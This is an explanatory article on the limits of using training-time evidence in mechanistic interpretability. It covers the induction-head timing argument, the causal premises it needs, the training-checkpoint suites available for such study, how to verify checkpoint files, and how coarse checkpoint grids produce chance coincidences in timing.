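# Confounds and limits of developmental evidence for mechanistic interpretability

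## How the timing of events in training is used to identify a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. A network consists of a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows, so researchers have to reverse-engineer it. They try to find the mechanism behind a given behaviour, meaning the internal parts of the network that produce it and how those parts interact.

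Most work in mechanistic interpretability studies a network after training has ended, but some also uses developmental evidence, which is evidence about a trained network's mechanism that comes from how its parts and abilities changed during training. When an internal structure and an ability appear at the same point in training, researchers often argue that the structure is the mechanism behind the ability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the best-known argument of this kind in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They proposed that small components called induction heads give language models most of their ability to learn from the text they are given.

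### Several explanations can fit one network

A mechanistic explanation must include both an algorithm and a location, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call the "what" and the "where" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. For example, an explanation of how a network recognises rectangles might be that it detects edges, then right angles, then checks that there are four right angles, with specific neurons responsible for each step. Researchers test the location by switching off the rest of the network and seeing whether the behaviour survives. They test the algorithm by changing an intermediate value and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

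Many explanations of a network can pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible sub-network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 different ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found that 159 ways of mapping one or the other onto the network passed every intervention test. When they repeated the exercise on networks of several sizes, no network had exactly one circuit reading.

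Real language models have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, a small, early language model, finishes sentences such as "Anna and Tom were in the shop, and Tom gave the bag to". They found two sub-networks, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total. Deleting either one from the full network cut accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found in this way is one valid account among many. Their search deliberately penalised overlap, so the result shows that such pairs exist, but not how much the intact network relies on each.

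### What the history of training can add

A language model trains by predicting text. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average loss. Developers can save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. A researcher can run the same measurement on every checkpoint to find the onset of a structure or an ability, which is the point in training at which it appears under a stated rule.

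Suppose two sub-networks in a finished model both perform a task. The parts of one formed as the ability appeared, while the parts of the other had been in place for half the training run with no sign of the ability. The first is then the better candidate for the mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), similarly says that once researchers know when a change occurred, the components that changed in that window are candidates for the mechanism. They are only candidates, because timing cannot distinguish between two structures that formed together.

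Naomi Saphra made the general case for this approach in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She uses "creationism" to mean analysing a model's final state while ignoring how it came about. Saphra argues that a structure in a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training, as junk DNA is of evolution. An analyst who sees only the finished network can mistake either for a working part. Intervening on the finished network helps, but it also puts the network in unfamiliar conditions, where it may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the part under study.

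In an example from her own research, her coauthors trained text classifiers many times from different random seeds, and the resulting models fell into clusters that handled new data differently. Each run may have become trapped in one region of possible weight settings, or some runs may just have been slower and would have joined the better cluster with more training. The final models were consistent with both explanations. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models at the centre of a cluster became more strongly tied to it as training went on, which favoured trapping, although some models did cross to the better cluster.

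Some neurons in image classifiers are class-selective, meaning they respond strongly to one category of image and weakly to the rest. Earlier researchers had found that deleting these neurons from a trained network did little harm, so it was unclear why they existed. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed them through training. Selectivity rose sharply in the first pass through the data, then fell over the next three to five passes in the early and middle layers. Deleting the neurons did more damage in those early passes than later. Penalizing selectivity from the start of training significantly lowered the network's accuracy, but penalizing it only from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. The neurons therefore seem to be vestigial, with an early role that could not have been inferred from the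 finished network. They were important early only by comparison with later training, since deleting neurons at random hurt these layers more at every stage, and how the selective neurons help remains unknown.

The penalty experiment makes that case persuasive, and Saphra's essay in The Gradient calls for this kind of experiment. "Causal claims require interventions!" she writes, drawing a comparison to antibiotic resistance, which biologists study by deliberately exposing bacteria to the drug instead of waiting for a natural experiment. She makes a more modest request of every interpretability researcher, which is to repeat the analysis of a final model on several intermediate checkpoints and see whether the explanation still makes sense.

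Some changes during training are planned, which makes its history harder to interpret. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, is the most important setting here, and its planned course is called the learning-rate schedule. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes two common schedules. Both usually begin with a warmup, in which the rate rises steadily from zero to a peak, because large corrections at the very start can make training unstable. A cosine schedule then lowers the rate gradually along a curve, while a warmup–stable–decay schedule holds it constant and lowers it only at the end. Cosine was the earlier standard, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), and large projects have recently adopted warmup–stable–decay.

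Developers often change several training settings at once. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that a Tamil language model's loss dropped at the start of the decay phase, when the learning rate began to fall, the mix of training data changed, and the length of the training text doubled from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. The developers acknowledge that they cannot tell from the loss curve how much each change contributed. If a new structure had also formed in the network at that point, it might have been a schedule artifact, meaning a change in the network that is caused by a planned change in training settings but mistaken for an internal development.

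### Induction heads

The models in the 2022 case are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, most of which contain several attention heads. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They were also the first to describe induction heads, in transformers small enough to reverse-engineer almost completely.

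An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Suppose a text has the form A B ... A, where A is "Marie" and B is "Curie". At "Curie", a head in an earlier layer copies in the information that the previous token was "Marie". When "Marie" appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, attends to the position that carries this information and raises the probability of "Curie" as the next token. The same rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared side by side in training, so it does not depend on memorised pairs.

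Induction requires two attention heads in successive layers. A single head computes its attention by comparing two tokens, and without information from an earlier layer it has no access to the token before either one. An ordinary one-layer transformer therefore cannot form induction heads, which made it a useful comparison for Olsson and colleagues.

They define in-context learning broadly, as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because it has more context to draw on. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a model that gains from context has a negative score. The figures below give the size of the gain as a positive number.

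### The 2022 argument from timing

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and offered six arguments for their hypothesis, the first of which is based on timing. In models with more than one layer, the gain from context stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of the run, at a similar level in small and large models. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. In the large models, the whole rise took place within roughly the first 1–2% of training.

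Induction heads formed in the same window. To detect them, the researchers fed each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how strongly each head, during the repeat, attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Some heads' scores jumped from low to high. The loss curve showed a bump, a stretch of visibly steeper improvement, which was the only place in the run where the curve was not convex. The researchers also recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, compressed each list of losses to two coordinates, and plotted the checkpoints as a path, which changed direction sharply inside the window. They call the episode a phase change, a short stretch of training in which a measured quantity changes much faster than before or after. The one-layer model had no bump, no sharp turn in its path, no induction heads and little gain from context.

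The agreement among these measurements is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The gain from context, the bump and the turn are all calculated from the model's losses, so a single large change in its predictions could produce all three. Only the head scores measure something inside the network.

Predictions of individual tokens tie the change more closely to induction. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, the models improved mainly on sequences that had already occurred, such as the later tokens of "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This error is stronger evidence than the improvements, because newly formed induction heads would produce it and it would not be expected from general progress in language modelling. However, the evidence comes from a single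 passage, and the researchers call it anecdotal.

They rated Argument 1 as a whole as medium-strength, correlational evidence for models of every size, and wrote that they had only shown induction heads forming at the same time as in-context learning. They argued for a causal link because two such sharp changes were unlikely to coincide by chance across so many models, and because the simplest connection is that induction heads drive the improvement. Over 75% of the final gain arises in the window, and one might "naively" credit that share to induction heads. They also acknowledged that their large models had few checkpoints, that some deeper change could have produced both events, and that the score has a weakness. It compares predictions at two positions in a text, and predictions at the 50th token keep improving throughout training. Holding the gain at 0.4 nats over this improving baseline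 may take additional mechanisms, even though the score stays flat.

### The inference in five premises

Written out in full, the argument that a structure is the mechanism behind an ability because the two appeared together needs five premises:

1. The onset of the structure and the onset of the ability coincide.
2. The coincidence is too regular to be chance.
3. No change from outside the network, in the training settings or the data, caused both.
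4. No other change inside the network caused both.
5. The structure still does the work at the end of training.

Whether two onsets appear to coincide depends on the rule used to date them and on which training steps have checkpoints. Two events that fall between the same pair of checkpoints look simultaneous, whatever their true order. Olsson and colleagues, for example, had only 15 points in time for their large models. This limits causal claims because a structure that forms after an ability cannot have given rise to it. To check the order, researchers can use a run with closely spaced checkpoints and date both onsets by rules chosen before seeing the result.

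If the two onsets move together across random seeds, model sizes and datasets, chance is no longer a serious explanation. The 2022 evidence is good on this count, though the number of models somewhat overstates its strength. Except in the experiments with a different dataset, Olsson and colleagues trained all their models on the same tokens in the same order, so an oddity in the text around the 2.5-billionth token could have affected every model. Some small models trained on other data went through the same phase change, which makes this explanation unlikely.

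To rule out an outside cause, a researcher first compares the onsets with scheduled changes in the training settings, then retrains the model with a different schedule to see whether the onsets move with it. Olsson and colleagues report that their window matches no scheduled change in the learning rate, its warmup or weight decay (a setting that continually shrinks the weights).

A common cause inside the network is much harder to exclude. Olsson and colleagues suggest one candidate, which is that the phase change may be the point when a model first becomes able to use one layer's output in a later layer. Induction heads need that ability, and so might many other mechanisms that draw on context. If so, induction heads and in-context learning would appear together in every model, at every size and on every dataset, and a one-layer model would have neither. These are the same observations as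 in Argument 1, so repeating them would not help exclude a common cause. It would help to measure the other structures that change in the window and then carry out a training-time intervention, which deliberately blocks, delays or hastens one structure so that researchers can see what else changes. Olsson and colleagues tried this in their smeared-key experiment, where they altered the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily.

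The last premise links a network's training history to its finished state. The usual test is to remove the structure from later checkpoints, including the final one, and measure how much of the ability is lost. Barez and colleagues point out that this shows only that the behaviour needs the structure at that checkpoint, not that the structure's formation caused the ability to develop. The full claim therefore needs evidence from both timing and removal. In their small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads took away almost all in-context learning, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. They did not run this test on their full-scale models, where the compute needed to remove each head in turn grows faster than the model, and they concede that their case is weaker for the end of training than for the phase change. Biderman, Khan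 and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which Saphra co-wrote, call induction heads a success story for the study of training. They also cite later evidence that language models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it in their weights.

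## Finding a model with usable training checkpoints

A researcher can test these premises only on a training run whose developers kept the right records. Most developers publish a model's final weights and nothing from earlier in training. A few release an open suite, which is a family of models with intermediate checkpoints and training data. The main ones are Pythia, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and the OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Researchers can also train a small model themselves and save checkpoints as often as they need, which may be the only way to study very brief events.

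### What each kind of question requires

Early events need early checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, but the timing depends on the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different batch sizes and text lengths and fitted a formula to the results:

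U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps before induction heads start to form, B is the number of sequences per step, C is the number of tokens per sequence, and T is a constant of about 574,000. Multiplying U by B × C gives the onset in tokens. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed onsets in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), and model size made no significant difference. With Pythia's settings of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts an onset at about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. That is well before the 2022 window, partly because the formula predicts only when the rise starts. If a suite's first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, it is too late to show the start on either estimate.

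Questions about order need closely spaced checkpoints, since a researcher can tell which of two events came first only if a checkpoint falls between their onsets. Tokens are a better unit than steps for comparing spacing across suites, because a step in one suite can cover four times as much text as a step in another.

To find out whether something in the training text caused a change, a researcher has to know which text the model was trained on at each step. Developers shuffle the documents and cut them into sequences before training, so the suite has to include the shuffled data or the code that recreates the order, not just a copy of the dataset.

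Many training-time interventions require restarting a run partway through, and continuing the original run exactly takes more than the saved weights. An optimizer turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights, and most language models are trained with Adam or a close relative of it. For every weight, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients (how steeply the loss changes with that weight) and of their squares, and uses them to set the next change. These averages are the main part of the optimizer state. If a researcher restarts from the weights alone, the averages begin again at zero and the first steps differ from the original run even with no intervention. Comparison with a control run restarted in the same way can still be fair, but neither run continues the original. An exact continuation also requires the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data, and the state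 of the random number generators.

Training runs with several seeds are needed to distinguish a regular pattern from an accident of one run. If the seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the data, comparing the runs cannot show which of the two changed when an onset occurred.

Finally, the models must have the ability being studied. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy on some tasks began to track how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data, but only after step 65,000 and mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. A suite of smaller models would have shown almost nothing, however many checkpoints it had. According to *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model does no better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and solves under 5%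 of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Researchers therefore cannot use it to study how those abilities develop.

### Pythia and PolyPythias

The original Pythia suite has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each set of eight, all models were trained on the same data in the same order.

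The checkpoint grid, meaning the set of steps at which the developers saved checkpoints, is the same for all 16 models:

- step 0, before any training;
- steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512;
- every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000.

Each model has 154 checkpoints. Each step covers 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens, so step 512 comes after 1.07 billion tokens, step 1,000 after 2.10 billion, and step 143,000 after 299.9 billion. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so training on it starts to repeat documents at around step 98,700. Anyone who finds a change near that step in a deduplicated model should first check whether it also appears in the standard one.

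Pythia's early checkpoints make it unusually suitable for work on induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues considered it the only available model family with checkpoints early enough. Even so, it has few checkpoints around the time induction heads are expected to form. The predicted onset, at about step 390, falls between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, and only the checkpoint at step 2,000 falls inside the window that Olsson and colleagues reported.

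The Hugging Face user teys7007 got around this by retraining a 160-million-parameter model and saving a checkpoint every 50 steps through part of early training (*Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*). On the task of choosing the right name to finish a sentence about two people, the model does worse than chance for a while during training. The dense checkpoints put its lowest point at step 2,850. The released suite would miss this because it has no checkpoint between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

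Researchers often use only some of the available checkpoints, which makes the grid coarser than it has to be. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) altered the internal activity of six Pythia models, at eight checkpoints each, in a direction that should have pushed them towards the right answer. This helped significantly in one of the 48 cases, the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. The paper rightly draws no conclusion about timing from this single result. Pythia has seven more checkpoints between those two steps, and testing them could answer part of the timing question.

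*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides repeated runs of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each size. Every run has checkpoints at the same 154 steps, and the release includes the shuffled data for each seed. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the contents of the batches. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so the sequences themselves differ between seeds, not just their order. Van der Wal and colleagues also point to an older set of ten GPT-2 runs, at 124 million and 355 million parameters, with 600 checkpoints each.

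### OLMo and Olmicro

The OLMo models are larger than Pythia or were trained for far longer, so they are better for studying abilities that develop late, but they are poorly suited to studying induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues decided against the original OLMo because its checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the first comes after 4 billion tokens of training.

OLMo 2, the next generation, has the same weakness. The repository page Ai2's *OLMo* lists checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. It also reports that the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 3,896 billion tokens in 928,646 steps, or about 4.2 million tokens a step, so step 1,000 comes after 4.2 billion tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter model, step 1,000 comes after 8.4 billion. With OLMo 2's sequences of 4,096 tokens, the formula puts the onset of induction heads in the 7-billion-parameter model at about 250 steps, or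 1.1 billion tokens. This goes somewhat beyond the range in which the formula was tested, which ended at 2 million tokens a step, but the onset would have to come four times later than predicted for the first checkpoint to catch it.

Ai2 later added early checkpoints for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 1 billion parameters. Ai2's model card *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* describes a new run from the original's step 0, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. At 2.1 million tokens a step, the first comes after 2.1 billion tokens. That is twice as early as for the 7-billion-parameter model, but still after the formula's predicted onset of about 0.7 billion tokens. Training on many processors is not perfectly repeatable, and Ai2 warns that the new run is not identical to the original. The two can be compared directly only at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, because the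 original's Hugging Face repository has checkpoints only every 10,000 steps in this range, rather than the 1,000 generally promised. Researchers should therefore list a model's checkpoints before planning a study around them.

Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, has a checkpoint at step 0 but does not appear to have more closely spaced checkpoints early in training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used Olmo 3 checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on to 1,413,814. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 steps again cover about 4.2 billion tokens.

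The newest suite is Olmicro, which Ai2 announced on 30 November 2026 in *Introducing Olmicro*. Its five models range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and were all trained with one recipe, as Pythia's were. The Korean summary *Olmicro* counts 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, an average of 341 per model, and lists optimizer state, training data, code and logs among the released files. The models are small but have abilities that Pythia's lack, so researchers can use them to study questions that they can't study with Pythia.

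Their design makes comparison with older work harder. Olmicro has four layers of a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet for every layer of ordinary attention (oaoage, *Ai2 の Olmicro*, 2026). A recurrent layer reads the text in order and carries a running summary forward, so it could supply the information about the previous token that an induction head needs. In Pythia, that information has to come from an earlier attention head. If induction appeared at a different point in training in Olmicro than in Pythia, the architecture would be one possible reason.

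### The suites compared

The token counts for OLMo cover the first and longest stage of training. A dash marks a detail to look up in the suite's own files.

| Suite | Parameters | Training tokens | First checkpoint after step 0 | Later spacing | Optimizer state | Data | Runs per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M–12B | 300 billion | Step 1 (2.1 million tokens) | Doubling to step 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) | Partial | Public, with order | One on each version of the Pile |
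| PolyPythias | 14M–410M | 300 billion | Step 1 (2.1 million) | As Pythia | — | Public, with order for each seed | Nine, plus the original |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1B | 4.0 trillion | Step 10,000 (21 billion) | 10,000 steps at first | — | Public | One |
| OLMo 2 1B early training | 1B | 78 billion | Step 1,000 (2.1 billion) | Every 1,000 steps to 37,000 | — | Public | One |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7B | 3.9 trillion | Step 1,000 (4.2 billion) | 1,000 steps or less, according to Ai2 | — | Public | One |
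| Olmo 3 7B | 7B | 5.9 trillion | Step 1,000 (4.2 billion) | — | — | Public | One |
| Olmicro | 275M–2.7B | — | — | 1,707 checkpoints across five models | Yes | Public | — |

Ai2 trained OLMo 2 with several seeds in a short second stage, which used about 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text for the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models. Those runs all start from the same first-stage checkpoint, so they cannot show whether an event early in training would happen again with a different seed. Ai2 publishes OLMo 2 in both Hugging Face's format and its own training format, and the training-format release is the place to look for optimizer state.

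The open projects Apertus, LLM360, SmolLM3 and Marin also have intermediate checkpoints. A researcher considering one of them should check its repository for the information in the same columns, starting with the first checkpoint.

Pythia's optimizer files are in a separate set of repositories, in the format of GPT-NeoX, the software that trained the models. Pythia Paths, a set of research notes on the suite, reports that many of these repositories now hold optimizer files, and that the ones its author sampled also hold the schedule position and random-number state. Naming and coverage are inconsistent. Pythia Paths recommends testing the files before relying on them, by replaying one step and checking whether the loss and the resulting weights match the original.

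Restarting from step 0 requires no saved optimizer state, since Adam's averages are zero at that point, but it does not reproduce the original run. Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, retrained the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model from its published step 0 with the original software versions and data. After 128 steps, the cosine similarity between the new weights and the published ones was 0.9999, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. By step 1,000 it was 0.93. Li had fewer processors than EleutherAI and so had to add up each batch's gradients in a different grouping, which changes the rounding, and such small differences grow as training continues. A restarted run should therefore be compared with a control run on the same hardware, not with the published checkpoints.

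### Verifying a checkpoint

A file may not contain the checkpoint that its label describes. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked 23 Pythia checkpoints by computing a SHA-256 hash of each weight file, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical files and in practice different for any others. They found that the Pythia-2.8B checkpoints for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 load identical weights, and excluded them.

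This fault is dangerous because the files have the right names and sizes, they load without an error, and the model produces sensible text. A researcher who measured induction heads at those three steps would get the same score each time, and could conclude that the heads didn't change for the 266 billion tokens after step 16,000.

Li traced the problem through five generations of Pythia-2.8B repositories. In the current repository for the standard Pile, the single-file versions contain the same weights at every step. The weights in the version split into several files change from step to step, but each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint at that step. The training history therefore looks normal but belongs to a different model. EleutherAI has been fixing the files, so their contents depend on when they were downloaded.

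*Lagged Coupling* describes a rule that caught the single-file fault: hash every checkpoint and stop if any two steps of a run match. The rule would miss the split files because their hashes all differ. To catch those, a researcher also has to compare hashes between models.

Hashes can also differ when the weights are the same, because a file contains more than weights. EleutherAI's model card for the 70-million-parameter model states that step 143,000 is exactly the main version of the model. For the deduplicated model of that size, Pythia Paths found that the hashes of step 143,000 and the main version matched in one file format and differed in another. Loading both files and comparing the weights would settle such a case.

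Another check is to measure the loss at each checkpoint. An untrained model gives every token roughly equal probability, so with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens its loss at step 0 should be close to ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. If the checkpoint labeled step 0 has a loss of 3 nats, it is a trained model with the wrong label. At later checkpoints, the loss should fall along the curve in the training logs.

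Some errors concern what a checkpoint was trained on or how its developers counted steps, and no hash can reveal these:

- **The wrong dataset under a name.** Until late February 2026, according to Pythia Paths, the repositories for the standard 14- and 31-million-parameter models held models trained on the deduplicated Pile. The PolyPythias study used them as its original seed at those sizes, so its comparisons with the other nine seeds mix a change of seed with a change of data.
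- **The wrong dataset in training.** Li suspects that EleutherAI trained the deduplicated Pythia-2.8B on the standard Pile by mistake. Reruns on the standard Pile always ended closer to the published weights, though by small margins, while the 70-million-parameter control matched the deduplicated data as it should. Li calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. An earlier study, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), had already dropped Pythia-2.8B over a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the data order.
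- **Step labels with a different meaning.** Pythia Paths notes that in an archived first version of the suite, three sizes used batches twice as large, and EleutherAI doubled the step numbers to keep the token counts comparable. In those runs "step 1,000" is the 500th step.

Checkpoints can also be missing. Users reported in *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing* that Pythia-12B lacked at least nine checkpoints, and EleutherAI later uploaded them.

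Because maintainers replace files, a study should record exactly which ones it used. *ASCENT* (2026) is a good example. Its code requests each file by commit, the identifier of one fixed version of a repository, and the stored settings for most of its models include each file's size and hash. The software hashes the files again before loading them and stops if anything differs. For developmental work, the record should also include the file format, since two formats under one label can hold different weights, as they do for Pythia-2.8B.

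### How much storage checkpoints need

Developers usually store weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, so one checkpoint of a model with 12 billion parameters takes up 24 gigabytes. All 154 Pythia checkpoints at that size take up 3.7 terabytes.

Including optimizer state typically makes a checkpoint seven times as large as the weights alone. Adam stores two 4-byte averages per parameter, and training software usually keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of each weight so that rounding doesn't erase very small changes. With the 2-byte weights, this comes to 14 bytes per parameter.

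| Model | One checkpoint, weights only | One checkpoint with optimizer state | 154 checkpoints, weights only | 154 checkpoints with optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 24 GB | 168 GB | 3.7 TB | 25.9 TB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2 TB | 14 TB | 308 TB | 2.2 petabytes |

Few studies need the full grid. The 14 Pythia checkpoints from step 0 to step 3,000 cover the period in which induction heads form, and they take up 336 GB for the 12-billion-parameter model. A researcher who only wants measurements can download, test and delete one checkpoint at a time, so the weights never take up more than 24 GB of disk space. Researchers need the optimizer state only at steps from which they plan to restart training. The training data can take up more space than the checkpoints, since 300 billion tokens at 2 bytes each fill 600 GB.

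For a trillion-parameter model, the same 14 early checkpoints would take 28 TB without optimizer state. That is not much storage for a company able to train such a model, so storage alone does not explain why frontier developers publish no checkpoints.

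## Dating the events and choosing checkpoints before looking at the result

With verified checkpoints, researchers can date when the structure and the ability appear, but only to within the gap between two checkpoints. The dates also depend on what they measure, the rule they use to read an onset off a curve, and which checkpoints they test. Researchers who make these choices after looking at the curves can end up with matching dates for two unrelated events.

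### How a coarse grid creates coincidences

Olsson and colleagues spaced their checkpoints differently for small and large models. They saved the small models every 50 steps for 10,000 steps, which gave 200 checkpoints about 52 million tokens apart. They saved the large models at steps that doubled from 32 to 131,072, then once or twice more at the end, which gave 15 checkpoints for most of them and 14 for the largest.

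At step 2,048, all six large models had trained on 2.15 billion tokens. For four of them, the next two checkpoints are at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only the first is inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. The two largest models trained on more tokens per step after step 2,048, so their next checkpoint came after 4.3 billion tokens and may be outside the window.

Suppose induction heads formed in one of the four large models at 2.3 billion tokens, and the gain from context appeared at 4.2 billion. Both would be missing at the 2.15-billion checkpoint and present at the next one, so the two onsets would seem to coincide. The small models' checkpoints were saved often enough that about 36 would fall between the two onsets. The large model's results would look the same if the gain had come first.

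The precise timing evidence therefore comes from the small models. In a technical note, Olsson and colleagues place the small models' phase change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, somewhat earlier than the window they give in their main text. By either estimate, the small models have about 40 or more checkpoints inside the phase change.

### How often unrelated events coincide

Suppose two independent events are each equally likely to fall in any of the n intervals between checkpoints. The chance that both fall in the same interval is 1/n, which is 7% with 15 checkpoints (14 intervals) and 0.5% with 200 checkpoints (199 intervals).

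Researchers often search many structures for one that matches the ability. If they search k unrelated structures, the chance that at least one matches is:

1 − (1 − 1/n)^k

| Structures searched | 14 intervals | 199 intervals | Only 4 early intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 20 | 77% | 10% | Over 99% |

The last column covers the case where both events have to happen early in training, within the same four intervals. This is often more realistic, because many structures form early. More generally, if both onsets follow the same distribution, with probability p₁ of falling in the first interval, p₂ in the second and so on, they coincide with probability p₁² + p₂² + ... This sum is smallest when all the intervals are equally likely, so 7% is the minimum for such a pair on a 14-interval grid.

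When checkpoints are spaced by doubling, the chance that two unrelated onsets fall in the same interval depends heavily on whether onsets are equally likely in every interval or at every token. If they are equally likely at every token, the last interval would contain half of all onsets, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Two unrelated onsets would then fall in the same interval about a third of the time.

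The formula also assumes that the structures form independently. If all 20 always formed together, the chance would fall back to 7%, the same as for a single structure. Finally, the formula counts only exact matches. If a researcher also accepts neighbouring intervals as "the same time", the 14-interval chance for a single pair rises from 7% to 20%.

Most matches can be accidental even when each unrelated structure has a low chance of matching. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate structures are connected to the ability and always appear in the same interval as it does. With 14 intervals, about 7 of the other 95 would match by accident, so more than half of the matches would be accidental. With 199 intervals, the expected number of accidental matches is about 0.5.

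Finding that two events coincide in several models makes chance a less likely explanation only if their timing could have differed between models. For example, two unrelated events might each have a typical time that depends on batch size. If those times happened to match at one batch size, the events would coincide in every model trained with it. The same problem arises when models share a data order.

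### A dip that the released checkpoints place only roughly

The dense run of Pythia-160M that teys7007 published comes from *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026). Dahiya and Blondin gave models sentences like the earlier one about Anna and Tom, which should continue with the name that has appeared only once. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily prefer the repeated name. In the released 160-million-parameter model, accuracy at choosing between the two names falls to a low of 31.7% at step 2,000 and later recovers to nearly 100%. The model's loss on ordinary text keeps falling throughout.

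The released checkpoints show the dip but locate it only roughly. If accuracy fell and rose once, its true low point could lie anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000. The dense run's low point, at step 2,850, is within that range, but the difference between 2,000 and 2,850 can't be attributed to checkpoint spacing alone, because the dense model is a new run. According to teys7007, its loss at step 1,000 differed by 0.287 nats from that of a released model of the same size.

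Dahiya and Blondin trace the dip to two groups of attention heads: one copies the repeated name and makes it more likely as the next word, while the other lowers that name's probability but becomes effective only later. In the released model, they followed the head that did most to favour the correct name at the end of training. The share of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name rose from 0.9% at step 2,000 to 84.9% at step 3,000. Accuracy began to recover between the same two checkpoints, which are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so they cannot show which change started first.

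The dense run gives a clearer order for the two groups. The copying heads were already harmful at the earliest checkpoint Dahiya and Blondin tested, so the harm began at or before step 1,800. The suppressing heads were reliably helpful only from step 6,000. The released model showed the same order.

However, the evidence about which heads did the copying is weaker in the dense run. Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average over sentences without a repeated name, and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct name. The preference improved by 0.80 nats in the released model (95% interval 0.53 to 1.13) and by 0.18 nats in the dense run (0.004 to 0.36). They also compared the copying heads with 200 groups of similar heads. In the released model no other group had a similar effect, but in the dense run the best group had almost the same effect as the copying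 heads (0.316 nats against 0.319).

Dahiya and Blondin also tested suppression without relying on timing, by inserting the suppressing head's final weights into the released model at step 2,000. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%, so the head's later learning is enough to reverse the wrong preference in many sentences. Why copying develops first remains unknown, and they note that answering this would require changing the data or intervening in training.

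### How the onset rule changes the date

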